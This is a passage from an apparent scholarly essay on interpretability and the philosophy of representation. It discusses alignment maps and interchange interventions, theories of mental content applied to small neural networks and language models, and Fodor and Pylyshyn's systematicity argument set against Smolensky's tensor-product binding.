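Simpler maps are preferable because a complicated map can do the calculation itself, as the results on untrained models show. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, which suggests that the network was learning to do calculations that the map had to do before. They add that there is no principled rule for how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who use probes argued over the same question for years without settling it. Comparing each map's score with its score on an untrained network at least shows how much of the result is due to the map.

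Simplicity is harder to defend as a criterion for judging whether a circuit explains the network. Training rewards correct outputs, and the usual procedure doesn't require the network to use as few parts as possible. In the network with two copies of its input, the smallest circuits are wrong. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask why one extra node should disqualify an explanation.

Linearity, the assumption behind rotations, is better justified. The next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can directly use information that lies along a direction. Later layers may be unable to use information that only a complicated function could extract.

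One hypothesis about Network A is that its hidden layer represents the subject's group, mammal or fish, separately from the predicate's group, and that the output unit compares them. "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills" are both true, and this algorithm predicts that exchanging the subject's group between them will change both outputs to "false". No linear map can produce both results, because Network A's output depends on a single weighted sum of its hidden activations, and so the earlier argument about opposite signs applies. A sufficiently flexible map could produce them, provided the hidden vectors are all different, but we have good reason to reject such a map. Even if the hidden units represented the two groups separately, the output unit could not compare them using a single weighted sum, and no other layer remains to do so.

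The hypothesis that the hidden layer marks whether subject and predicate match passes a linear test, but it would pass for any network with one output unit. When we exchange the weighted sum that the output unit takes, we copy the donor's answer. So neither this exchange nor a probe for matching can rule out a more piecemeal solution.

In deeper networks, the case for linearity is partly empirical, because later layers can combine weighted sums in nonlinear ways. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map captures, but they know of no variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model. This may partly reflect how researchers search for variables. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and rotation-based alignment search all measure a feature by projecting a state onto a line.

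Linearity does not exclude every spurious result either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A direction among the layer's other neurons controls whether the next verb is singular (−0.5) or plural (0.5). The states for "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" are then (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the model continues both with "is".

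If we now exchange the component along the diagonal between the two axes, the man's state moves to (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". The subject's gender seems to control the number of the verb, although the only link between them is the diagonal selected by the map. The paper calls this a parasite feature and reports that distributed alignment search found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

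This illusion is easy to expose. If base and donor both contain "woman", the exchange changes nothing and the model still writes "is", where the supposed algorithm predicts "are". An error is harder to detect if the idle neuron records grammatical number itself. The diagonal then passes every exchange. The model does use number, as the algorithm assumes, but the map wrongly places part of the variable in the idle neuron. Exchanging each neuron separately would reveal the mistake, because the idle one has no effect by itself.

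Requiring a map to generalise to new inputs has the most obvious independent motive, since people usually want an explanation so that they can predict cases they haven't seen. This requirement also rules out some flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. But the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models, so whether a map passes the test depends on which inputs count as new.

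A fair test varies whatever the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant, after checking that the unaltered network still does the task under those changes. This algorithm considers only the order in which the names occur, so it implies that replacing "Juana" with another name should make no difference. Even a map that generalises perfectly can be wrong. The map that made the idle equality variable look useful works for every possible input because it follows a general rule. The argument from linearity excludes that map, and exchanging only the idle variable shows directly that the network never uses that variable.

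## Deciding whether a used structure is a representation

An exchange experiment can show that a network uses part of its internal state, but use alone does not make that part a representation. The float in a cistern rises with the water and closes the valve. We can explain how this works without saying that the float represents the water level or ever misrepresents it.

Stich asked Clark when a network begins to represent a pattern and when it misrepresents one. Answering him requires an account of what a structure needs, beyond being used, to count as a representation. Clark had observed that random starting weights represent nothing, so a network cannot learn by recombining innate concepts, as learners do in Jerry Fodor's model. Stich agreed, but this leaves open which parts of a trained network represent something, and what they represent. Stich added that if a network represents a pattern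 better as its accuracy improves, then representation in networks comes in degrees, which it does not for the symbols in Fodor's model.

### Ramsey's demand

Ramsey explains his own doubts about representation in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*. He compares representations to the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a solid sphere kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them, but he kept the spheres. Ramsey thinks that representations help explain thinking in classical theories, which treat it as the manipulation of symbols, but that most newer theories still use the word for things that don't help explain thinking by representing anything.

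Ramsey supports this by asking what a theory of the mind without representations would look like. It would presumably describe a mechanism whose internal states respond to particular inputs. But on one popular view, such states represent those inputs. Many researchers would add that whatever structure causes the mechanism's performance implicitly represents its know-how. Hidden units and the cistern's float would both count as representations by the first standard, as would weights and the length of the float's arm by the second. If any mechanism would qualify, Ramsey argues, "representation" means little more than "causally relevant" state.

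Philosophers call Ramsey's demand the job description challenge. Anyone who calls a state a representation must explain what it does as a stand-in for something else, beyond being a reliable cause. The first hidden unit of the first exclusive-or network comes on when at least one input bit is on. Its weights and bias explain when this happens and what follows, and it is hard to see what we add by saying that the unit stands for "at least one". Ramsey's complaint is fair here, but it is about how people describe such networks. He says explicitly that a theory can wrongly call some of its parts representations without being false in other respects.

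### A network that works from a map

Ramsey's verdict on the newer theories is negative only "by and large", and some networks may meet his demand. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) lists him among the philosophers who explain representation by structural correspondence. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things if we can pair them up so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Such correspondences are far too common to be enough for representation by themselves. Williams therefore also requires, as many others do, that the system exploit the correspondence and that its success depend on how good the correspondence is.

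A small hand-built network shows what this condition adds. Suppose four towns, P, Q, R and S, lie along a straight road at kilometres 0, 2, 5 and 9, and the network has to pick which of two towns is nearer to a third. Its first layer turns each town's name into a single activation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. Later units subtract these activations and compare the sizes of the differences. To decide whether P or R is nearer to Q, the network compares 0.2 with 0.3 and picks P. These four activations are enough to answer all twelve such questions.

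Now suppose that the activation for R is 0.3 by mistake. The network then gives exactly two wrong answers: that R is nearer to Q than P is, and that P is nearer to R than S is. A person who thought that R lay at kilometre 3 would make the same two errors. In a table of twelve stored answers, one faulty entry would make only one answer wrong.

The network computes its answers from the relations between these activations, and the answers are right because those relations match the road. So the activations do more than respond to names. This seems to be the kind of job Ramsey requires a representation to do, and the network does it without sentence-like symbols.

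We have no evidence that Network A works this way. Its hidden vectors for dogs and cats may lie close together, which could help explain why it gave the right answer about cats' legs. But it processes one proposition at a time, and no unit takes the distance between two propositions' vectors as input. So if its hidden layer represents something, it must be for a different reason.

### Harding's three conditions

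In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for representation that do not require a map. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for different theories to develop, not as a strict definition. They apply to parts of a system, so a state can satisfy them even if the system as a whole has no beliefs.

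We can apply all three to one hidden state, the difference between the two hidden activations in the first exclusive-or network. Its proposed content is that the bits differ.

Harding tests for information with a probe. The underlying quantity is the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) measures our uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) measures how much remains once we know the activations. If the four inputs are equally common, we start with one bit of uncertainty about whether the input bits differ. The hidden difference is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, so knowing the activations removes all the uncertainty, and the state carries the full bit.

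A network uses a property only if some ablation makes the property harder to read from the network's state, leaves the state otherwise unchanged and worsens the network's performance. Suppose we set the difference between the two activations to 0.5 for every input and leave their sum unchanged. The output unit subtracts 0.5 from the difference, which gives zero, so it stays off and the network now gets two of its four answers wrong.

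Harding adds that the ablation must defeat every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the rest of the network reads the state. In the exclusive-or network, the sum of the activations after the ablation is still 1 exactly when the bits differ, so a probe with its own hidden units could recover the answer from it. A single output unit cannot read the sum that way, so we should count only linear probes here, and by that standard the ablation succeeds.

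The third condition lets researchers explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding tests for such errors by intervening to correct the state.

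We can make the exclusive-or network err by cutting the connection from the second input bit to the first hidden unit. When only the second bit is on, both hidden units now stay off, as they do when neither bit is on, and the network wrongly outputs 0. Setting the difference to 1 corrects the output. A natural conclusion is that the hidden state misrepresented the bits as matching.

But this conclusion depends on the content we first proposed. In the damaged network, the difference is 1 exactly when the first bit is on and the second is off, so someone could say that the state now correctly represents "only the first bit is on". Harding's framework takes the property and its true value for each input as given. We can use it to test a proposed content, but we need something else to choose between rival proposals.

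### Carrying, usable and used

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists often use the word "representation" for different purposes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of usage. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. The paper does not rank the levels, because each serves a different kind of research.

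The exclusive-or networks show how the considerations come apart:

| State | Property | Carries information about it | Linear probe can read it | Network uses the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bits of either network | whether the bits differ | yes | no | yes |
| Difference between hidden units, first network | whether the bits differ | yes | yes | yes |
| Difference between hidden units, second network | which bit is on when they differ | yes | yes | no |

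Level 1 is so permissive that a person's heart rate counts as a representation of their excitement. Any non-constant function of the input represents it at this level, so even an untrained network represents its input. Processing also cannot add a representation of the input at this level, because no calculation on the input creates new information about it. Level 2 better describes what the first network's hidden layer achieves, because the layer puts information already present into a form that one unit can read.

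At Level 1, a representation also cannot be mistaken. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person reaches to the wrong side of an object, yet their visual states may carry as much information about its location as before. Or suppose a brain area responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, the area correctly represents the presence of one or the other. If we assume at Level 2 that its task is to identify people, its response to an outlet is a mistake.

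This partly answers Stich. Information and ease of decoding come in degrees, so at Levels 1 and 2 a network can represent a pattern more or less well, and representation needs no sharp starting point. But researchers who assume different tasks will find different errors, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 offers no way to decide which task is right. Level 3 does not fully settle the content either. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain helps it catch prey, but they still debate what the states there represent.

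### Shea's theory of content

Fodor called a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs usually cause but a horse can also cause in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so it represents the horse correctly.

Nicholas Shea argues that content depends on what a system's behaviour is for. On his account, internal states have content because they stand in relations to the world and interact in processes that use those relations to perform a function. The relation may be a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a structural correspondence, as between a map and a city. Processes such as natural selection and learning establish the functions by stabilising behaviour that has had certain results.

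Williams illustrates the theory with a frog that snaps at small dark flying things. Frogs keep this habit because such things have usually been flies, or at least nutritious. Catching a fly therefore counts as success and catching a pellet as failure, even if the frog cannot tell them apart. The theory also rules out irrelevant correspondences. Distances between activity patterns in the frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

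For a trained network, the obvious stabilising process is training, so Network A's function is to produce outputs close to its targets. Suppose a state in its hidden layer controls the output and is on for the ten propositions labelled true. That state might represent that the proposition is true, that subject and predicate match, or that the trainers labelled the proposition true. All three descriptions fit all sixteen training cases.

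Training responded directly only to the labels. If Ramsey and colleagues had labelled "Cats have gills" as true, backpropagation would have strengthened that answer just as readily. But they chose the labels because of facts about animals, so those facts help explain why the network acquired its weights. The match between subject and predicate might explain how the network succeeds. Shea's theory excludes accidental correlations, but it does not obviously select only one of these three contents.

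This account does give Stich a reasonable answer about when states acquire content. A random network's hidden states already correlate with its inputs, but they have no content because feedback has not yet stabilised any way of responding to them. They acquire content as training reinforces a useful way of responding. There may be no exact moment when this happens, but we need not treat every improvement in accuracy as an increase in representation, because a state can become more reliable while its content stays the same.

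If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what their states represent. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating Swampman, a perfect physical copy of a human being. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts the consequence that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, though they could acquire it as he learned from feedback. Similarly, if someone drew 73 random numbers that happened to match the weights and biases of Network A, every probe and intervention would give the same result on both networks, but only the trained one would have contents. If Shea is right, no experiment on a finished network can establish what its states represent unless we also know how the network came to be.

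Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to Shea's link between representation and success. A person who always holds a map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but they still have a map. Yetman therefore requires that exploiting the information makes behaviour robust, meaning that the behaviour persists through small changes in circumstances, whether or not it succeeds. Reversing the sign of Network A's output weights and output bias creates a similar case. Every answer flips between true and false, while the hidden vectors stay the same. This is a problem for any theory that requires current success. Shea can reply that training stabilised the hidden states before the reversal, so their contents could date from then.

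### Alternatives to a theory of content

Clark and Josefa Toribio look at the tasks a system performs, some of which they call representation-hungry. Baker and colleagues use the same idea for abilities that involve distant, non-existent or highly abstract things. An animal may be able to follow a visible wall by reacting to it directly, but planning a route it has never taken seems to require something inside it that stands in for the route. Exclusive-or is a tiny example of an abstract task, since the two inputs that require the answer 1 have no active bit in common.

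The best reply is that a task can at most show that something inside the system must make up for what the input does not directly provide. The questions about the four towns are about things that are not present, yet a system could answer them from a table of twelve answers, without a map. A representation-hungry task is therefore a good reason to look for representations, but we still have to examine the mechanism.

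Marco Facchin has examined reports of brain activity and denies that any of them shows a structural representation. Defenders usually point to place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the animal is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity mirrors the layout of the surroundings. As Williams describes the evidence, however, the account of how a rat could exploit this correspondence to find the shortest way to a goal comes from models of route planning. Facchin can therefore accept the correspondence and still ask whether anyone has observed a rat exploiting it.

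This doubt is harder to maintain about artificial networks in general. We know the road network has this kind of structure because we built it that way. In a trained network, researchers can alter any activation, so they can change one stored position and check whether the answers change in the pattern the map predicts.

Egan does not dispute such results, but she interprets them differently. On her deflationary view, a computational theory has to specify the mathematical function a mechanism computes. When scientists say the mechanism's states are about edges or distances, they add a gloss that connects the calculation to the ability they want to explain. The right gloss depends partly on their interests, and no special relation between the states and the world determines it. For the road network, the theory would be that the network subtracts numbers and compares the results, and "R is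 at kilometre 5" would be the gloss.

An opponent can reply that the subtraction explains why the network gives a certain answer, but not why the answer is right. Explaining that requires the match between the activations and the road, which is a fact about the network and its surroundings regardless of our interests. If training had produced these values, the match would also explain why training kept them. Egan can accept that the match exists but deny that it gives each state a single, determinate content, which narrows the disagreement. The three candidate contents in Network A give her some support.

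Another approach is to explain how the notion of representation helps scientists, without settling what property the word names. Calling some neurons a representation of location helps researchers build and understand a model of the brain's causal structure, since it suggests what affects those neurons and what they affect. This explains why the term is useful even in laboratories that have never agreed on a definition. But if some attributions are wrong, usefulness can't fully account for the notion. A researcher who thought the hidden difference in the second exclusive-or network guided its output would build a bad model of that network, and we can explain the mistake only by what the network does.

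### Language models

Yetman argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of large language models, against the view that these models only memorise text and look up likely continuations. Yetman sets four conditions for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman includes no separate condition about misrepresentation. Yetman also leaves open whether the models represent the world or only features of text.

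Williams takes up the question Yetman leaves open. Many language models receive only text, so it is hard to see how their states could be about cities or colours. In one study, the similarities between a model's activation vectors for colour words partly mirrored the similarities between the colours. But the ways people use colour words may also mirror those similarities. If so, a model that exploited only the statistics of the words would match the colours as a side effect.

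Williams cites a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as evidence that models exploit relations between vectors. The researchers found that language models answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular vector at certain layers. When they added this vector to the state for another country, the model tended to move towards that country's capital, for example from China to Beijing. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams calls it somewhat speculative to conclude that the models calculate the offset between a country and its capital and then reuse it. Even if they do, that would not settle whether the offset is about cities or words.

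Whether a structure the model uses is a representation depends on what counts as success for the model. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word. Following Shea, Williams uses a model's training to determine its task. Pre-training adjusts a model to predict the next token, even when the likely continuation is false. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and their preferences shape further training. Because people judge answers partly by their meaning, this stage can give the model a different task.

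Williams concludes that there is a real possibility that text-only models represent the world. But raters' judgments have the same problem as Network A's labels, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would prefer the answer "Warsaw". Training on problems with independently checked answers, such as whether a program runs correctly, would make success depend more on the facts.

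Landau and Keren are more doubtful about current claims, but they criticise a different kind of evidence. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models improve, they become more alike in which inputs produce similar internal states, because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that even if two models organise inputs in the same way, this doesn't determine what either represents. They also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that many of the reported similarities between models disappeared after correcting for the greater number of chance matches in larger models. Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the vehicles, show their causal role and explain how they contribute to success and failure. Yetman could accept all of this, since his own conditions also require more than similarity.

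Some apparent disagreements arise because "representation" is used in different senses. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world. This claim is about what the whole model represents, in the way a scientific model represents its target. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates this relational sense from the functional one, in which a representation is an internal mechanism that affects behaviour. He argues that a deep learning model resembles a highly idealised scientific model, and that we have no general reason to think its individual units or weights represent aspects of the target. Neither argument rules out a direction inside a language model functioning as a representation of Poland's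 capital.

A more substantial disagreement is about which operations are enough. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a relation between vehicles represents something only if the system has an operation that exploits that relation. The road network has subtraction, while language models have attention, which compares vectors at different positions in a text and uses the result to set how much information passes between them. Mallory therefore thinks that attention gives the model access to information that lies only in the relations between vectors, and that a single model may contain several kinds of vehicle and format.

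*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A system has what the paper calls content-manipulable representations if its operations follow content even where the statistics of text would lead to a different result. The paper cites experiments from 2024 in which models' answers followed surface wording and order instead of logical structure, but it does not claim to prove that language models lack such representations. The experiments could not prove this, because they tested models that have since been replaced and because a system may have a suitable representation but sometimes fail to use it. A more direct test would be to tell a model that Poland's capital is now Kraków and ask where foreign ambassadors to Poland will probably work. If the model answers "Kraków", one could replace the internal state that supposedly carries the new fact and see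 whether the answer returns to "Warsaw".

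## Testing whether a representation has constituents

A model that has learned that Kraków is now Poland's capital might store this fact in a state with no parts, much as a logic textbook can use a single letter for a whole sentence. Or the state might combine a constituent for Poland with one for Kraków, and the model might reuse these constituents in other representations, such as those of Kraków's age or Poland's borders. The model would have a structured representation only in the second case.

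The best-known argument that thinking requires such constituents dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used it against connectionism.

### Systematicity and the dilemma

Anyone who understands the sentence "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn use the term "systematicity" for this connection between the ability to understand some sentences and the ability to understand certain others. It would not exist if people learned languages by memorising a huge phrase book. A phrase-book learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary, by contrast, is like a phrase book, since someone can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

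Constituents explain why people who understand one sentence can understand others made of the same parts. Suppose that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and that "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases. Anyone who knows this can form all four sentences about who loves whom. If sentences had no parts, we would have no reason to expect someone who understands one to understand another. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought. They argue that because people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, the two mental representations must consist of the same parts.

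An older argument relied on productivity, the supposed ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that argument, but many connectionists denied that people have this ability. The argument from systematicity needs only short sentences that everyone understands. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expect to find systematicity in animals. It would be odd if we could train an animal to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never the picture in which the triangle is larger.

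*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionism is inadequate as a theory of how the mind is organised. But if the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do, then connectionism is not an alternative to the theory it was supposed to replace.

Training a network on both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" does not explain why the ability to understand one always comes with the ability to understand the other. A phrase-book learner who had memorised both sentences would also understand both. Giving the network one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the loved does not help either. The word "John" appears in our labels for both units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that if the two features are atomic, they are no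 more closely related to each other than either is to "has a handle".

Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, notes that this is an inference to the best explanation, so it holds only as long as nobody has an equally good explanation without symbols. Clark proposed one in a book that Green (1994) reviewed. According to Green, Clark suggests that systematicity may be a "knowledge-driven achievement", meaning that people may acquire it by learning about a systematic subject and need not have it built in. This is a reasonable reply about people, but it leaves open what the learning produces, which could be constituents.

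### Tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky says he began his work on tensor products in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method lets a single pattern of activation represent a structure whose parts all share the same units.

We first divide the structure into roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent and Mary the role of patient, the one the action affects. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, we take their tensor product f ⊗ r, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is f_i × r_j. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

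S = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …

Each entry of S is the activation of one unit. Let John be (1, 0), Mary (0, 1), agent (1, 1) and patient (1, −1). This example omits the verb, which would need a role of its own. John ⊗ agent then has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), while Mary ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Their sum represents "John loves Mary" and has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). "Mary loves John" has the same rows in the opposite order, (1, −1) and (1, 1).

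To find out who the agent is, we multiply the matrix by the agent vector and halve the result:

"John loves Mary": ½ (1 + 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which is John

"Mary loves John": ½ (1 − 1, 1 + 1) = (0, 1), which is Mary

The patient drops out because the two role vectors are orthogonal. Multiplying by the patient vector and halving returns the patient in the same way.

In this example each name still has its own row. The first row is John's and shows which role he fills, so someone could fairly say that this part of the state is John. This separation disappears if we change the names' vectors to John = (1, 1) and Mary = (1, −1). The table lists the four activations for each sentence, with the first row of the matrix followed by the second.

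| Sentence | Activations | Third plus fourth | Third minus fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (2, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Mary loves John | (2, 0, 0, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| John loves John | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Mary loves Mary | (2, 0, −2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

Now no single unit represents John or identifies the agent. The third unit, for example, is 0 in both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". But the sum of the last two units is 2 when John is the agent and −2 when Mary is, and their difference identifies the patient in the same way. The third network for hierarchical equality stored its two variables like this, along directions that became visible only after a rotation.

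The role vectors do not have to be orthogonal. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky says that linearly independent role vectors are enough for exact recovery, although each role then needs a special vector to extract its filler. Suppose agent is (1, 0), patient is (1, 1), and the names keep their original vectors. "John loves Mary" then has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying by the agent vector returns (1, 1), a mixture of John and Mary, but multiplying by (1, −1) returns (1, 0), John alone.

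Recovery becomes inexact when there are more roles than the role vectors have components. Suppose we add a third role, such as instrument, to the two orthogonal roles and give it the vector (1, 0). Recovering the agent then gives John plus half of whatever fills the new role. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, meaning that the network has no fixed limit on the size of structures, but recovery becomes less accurate as they grow.

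Some human errors look like saturation. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that people can hardly understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with a longer sentence that everyone finds easy, a chain of relative clauses about a dog, a cat, a rat and the house that Jack built. If saturation depended only on the number of filled roles, the longer sentence should be harder. A defender of tensor products would have to add that people can finish one clause and free its roles before starting the next.

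The method also requires choosing roles, and a network does not always use the obvious ones. In NETtalk's input, the roles were the seven letter positions. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network defined roles by neighbouring sounds instead. In "week", for example, the vowel fills the role "between w and k". Smolensky shows that this role is a tensor product of the two neighbouring sounds, with some of the resulting units left out.

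### Recovering a constituent and having one

Fodor and Pylyshyn say that when a symbol system represents "A and B", the representation literally contains the representation of A. No part of the state (2, 0, 0, 2) can be separated out as a representation of John. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, van Gelder (1989) uses this contrast to distinguish concatenative from functional compositionality. A way of combining representations is concatenative if it preserves the constituents inside the whole, as writing does with words. It is functionally compositional if there are general, effective and reliable processes for building the whole from its constituents and for taking it apart again. Concatenation is only one way to meet the second condition.

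His example uses Gödel numbers, which encode logical formulas as whole numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5, the formula "not P" has the number 2^3 × 3^5 = 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers 3 and 5 as exponents, yet neither numeral appears in it. Van Gelder places tensor products in the same class, along with a network by Jordan Pollack that stores sequences as patterns over its hidden units and can then recover them.

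The word "general" in his definition excludes lookup tables. If we numbered the four sentences about John and Mary from 1 to 4, a table could recover the agent from each number, but it would be useless for a fifth sentence. With the tensor product, the same operation recovers the agent whatever the name. A flexible alignment map should be distrusted for the same reason, because it can also act as a lookup table.

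Van Gelder concludes that a network can represent structure without being a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that a representation without symbols has no structure for mental processes to respond to. But functionally compositional states can resemble each other in systematic ways, and processes could respond to those similarities. In the table above, "John loves Mary" is at a distance of 2.83 from "John loves John", which has the same agent, and 4 from "Mary loves John", which has the same names in swapped roles. Van Gelder admits that connectionists had barely begun to design processes that use such similarities, and that the best argument for symbols might be that nobody could make these processes work for the full range of human thought.

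In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that constituents of this type cause nothing. A symbol system processing a sentence contains symbols for its words, which can affect what the system does, but a network in the state (2, 0, 0, 2) contains only four activations. We can calculate from them that John is the agent, but in their view a constituent that exists only in our calculation can't explain anything the network does.

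Smolensky thinks that symbolic descriptions of the information in a network are often useful and should be taken seriously, but that symbol manipulation can only approximate the actual processing, which satisfies many soft constraints at once. Even the operations that build and take apart a tensor product may be mathematical relations that the analyst uses, which no part of the network carries out. Guarini defends this view in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, arguing that constituents at one level of description account for systematicity while the causes are at another, so the network need not implement a classical architecture.

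The causal objection is too strong, because we can say which constituent made the difference to a later unit even when two constituents occupy the same units. Suppose a later unit averages the four activations. Its value is 1 when John is the agent and 0 when Mary is. In "John loves Mary", the binding John ⊗ agent is (1, 1, 1, 1) and contributes 1 to this unit, while Mary ⊗ patient is (1, −1, −1, 1) and contributes 0.

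The objection does expose a gap, because the state (2, 0, 0, 2) is also the sum of (2, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0, 2) ⊗ (0, 1), which have different fillers and different roles. This state alone doesn't determine which pair is correct, so we have to look at the network's other states and at what the later units do with them. Even a network with a separate unit for each name in each role counts as a tensor product, since Smolensky treats that design as a special case of his method. But such a network may have no processing that treats John the lover and John the loved as the same person.

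Moving a filler from one role to another can test for such processing. Suppose we move the filler of the agent role in "John loves Mary" into the patient role of "Mary loves Mary". With the vectors above, the state changes from (2, 0, −2, 0) to (2, 0, 0, −2), which is the state for "Mary loves John". If the network then outputs that John is loved, along with the other conclusions it usually draws from that sentence, it uses one constituent for John in both roles. A network with two unrelated codes for John, one for each role, could pass every test that exchanges fillers within a role and still fail this one.

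Hadley reports that Fodor and McLaughlin also required a theory to show that anyone who can think one of the two thoughts must, by a law of nature, be able to think the other. Smolensky showed only that a network could be systematic. Hadley adds that, if their analysis is right, it is doubtful whether any connectionist system at the time could meet the challenge.

This demand is hard for symbol systems to meet too. A grammar could have two classes of noun phrase, one for subjects and one for objects, with "John" only in the first. A speaker with that grammar would have constituents but could not say "Mary loves John". To rule this out, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of distinguishing subject phrases from object phrases in this way. That evidence is about how children learn, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation also depends on more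 than the existence of constituents.

The argument did not end in agreement. *On being systematically connectionist* says that its authors knew of no major defender of symbols who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. Smolensky answered Fodor and McLaughlin in a sixty-seven-page paper, and McLaughlin (1997) could reply to it only in part in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. In the same year, Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described Smolensky's vectors as encoding the tree structures of classical theory but maintained that the solution still did not work.

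### Words in positions they have never had

Smolensky and van Gelder showed what a designer could build. Whether training produces anything similar is an empirical question, which early researchers usually tested by checking how a network handled sentences outside its training set.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a promising result that Elman published in 1991. He trained networks to predict the next word in sentences with a 23-word vocabulary, some of which had relative clauses inside other relative clauses. In a sentence that begins "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats", the main verb has to be "runs", not "run", because it agrees with "man" rather than "dogs" or "cats". After intensive training, some networks activated exactly the words that could grammatically come next, even in sentences they had not seen.

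Gary Marcus replied that such networks cannot extend this performance to new words, which he took as a sign that they associate examples rather than master rules. Phillips (1994) had similarly argued in *Connectionism and Systematicity* that the feedforward and recurrent networks of the time, as researchers used them, could not show strong systematicity, which roughly means handling words in positions where those words never appeared in training.

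For some networks we can see why. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit that sends a signal through it. Suppose a network has a separate input unit for Mary as the agent, and Mary is never the agent in training. That unit is always off, so the weights leading out of it never change. When Mary appears as the agent after training, those weights still have their random initial values.

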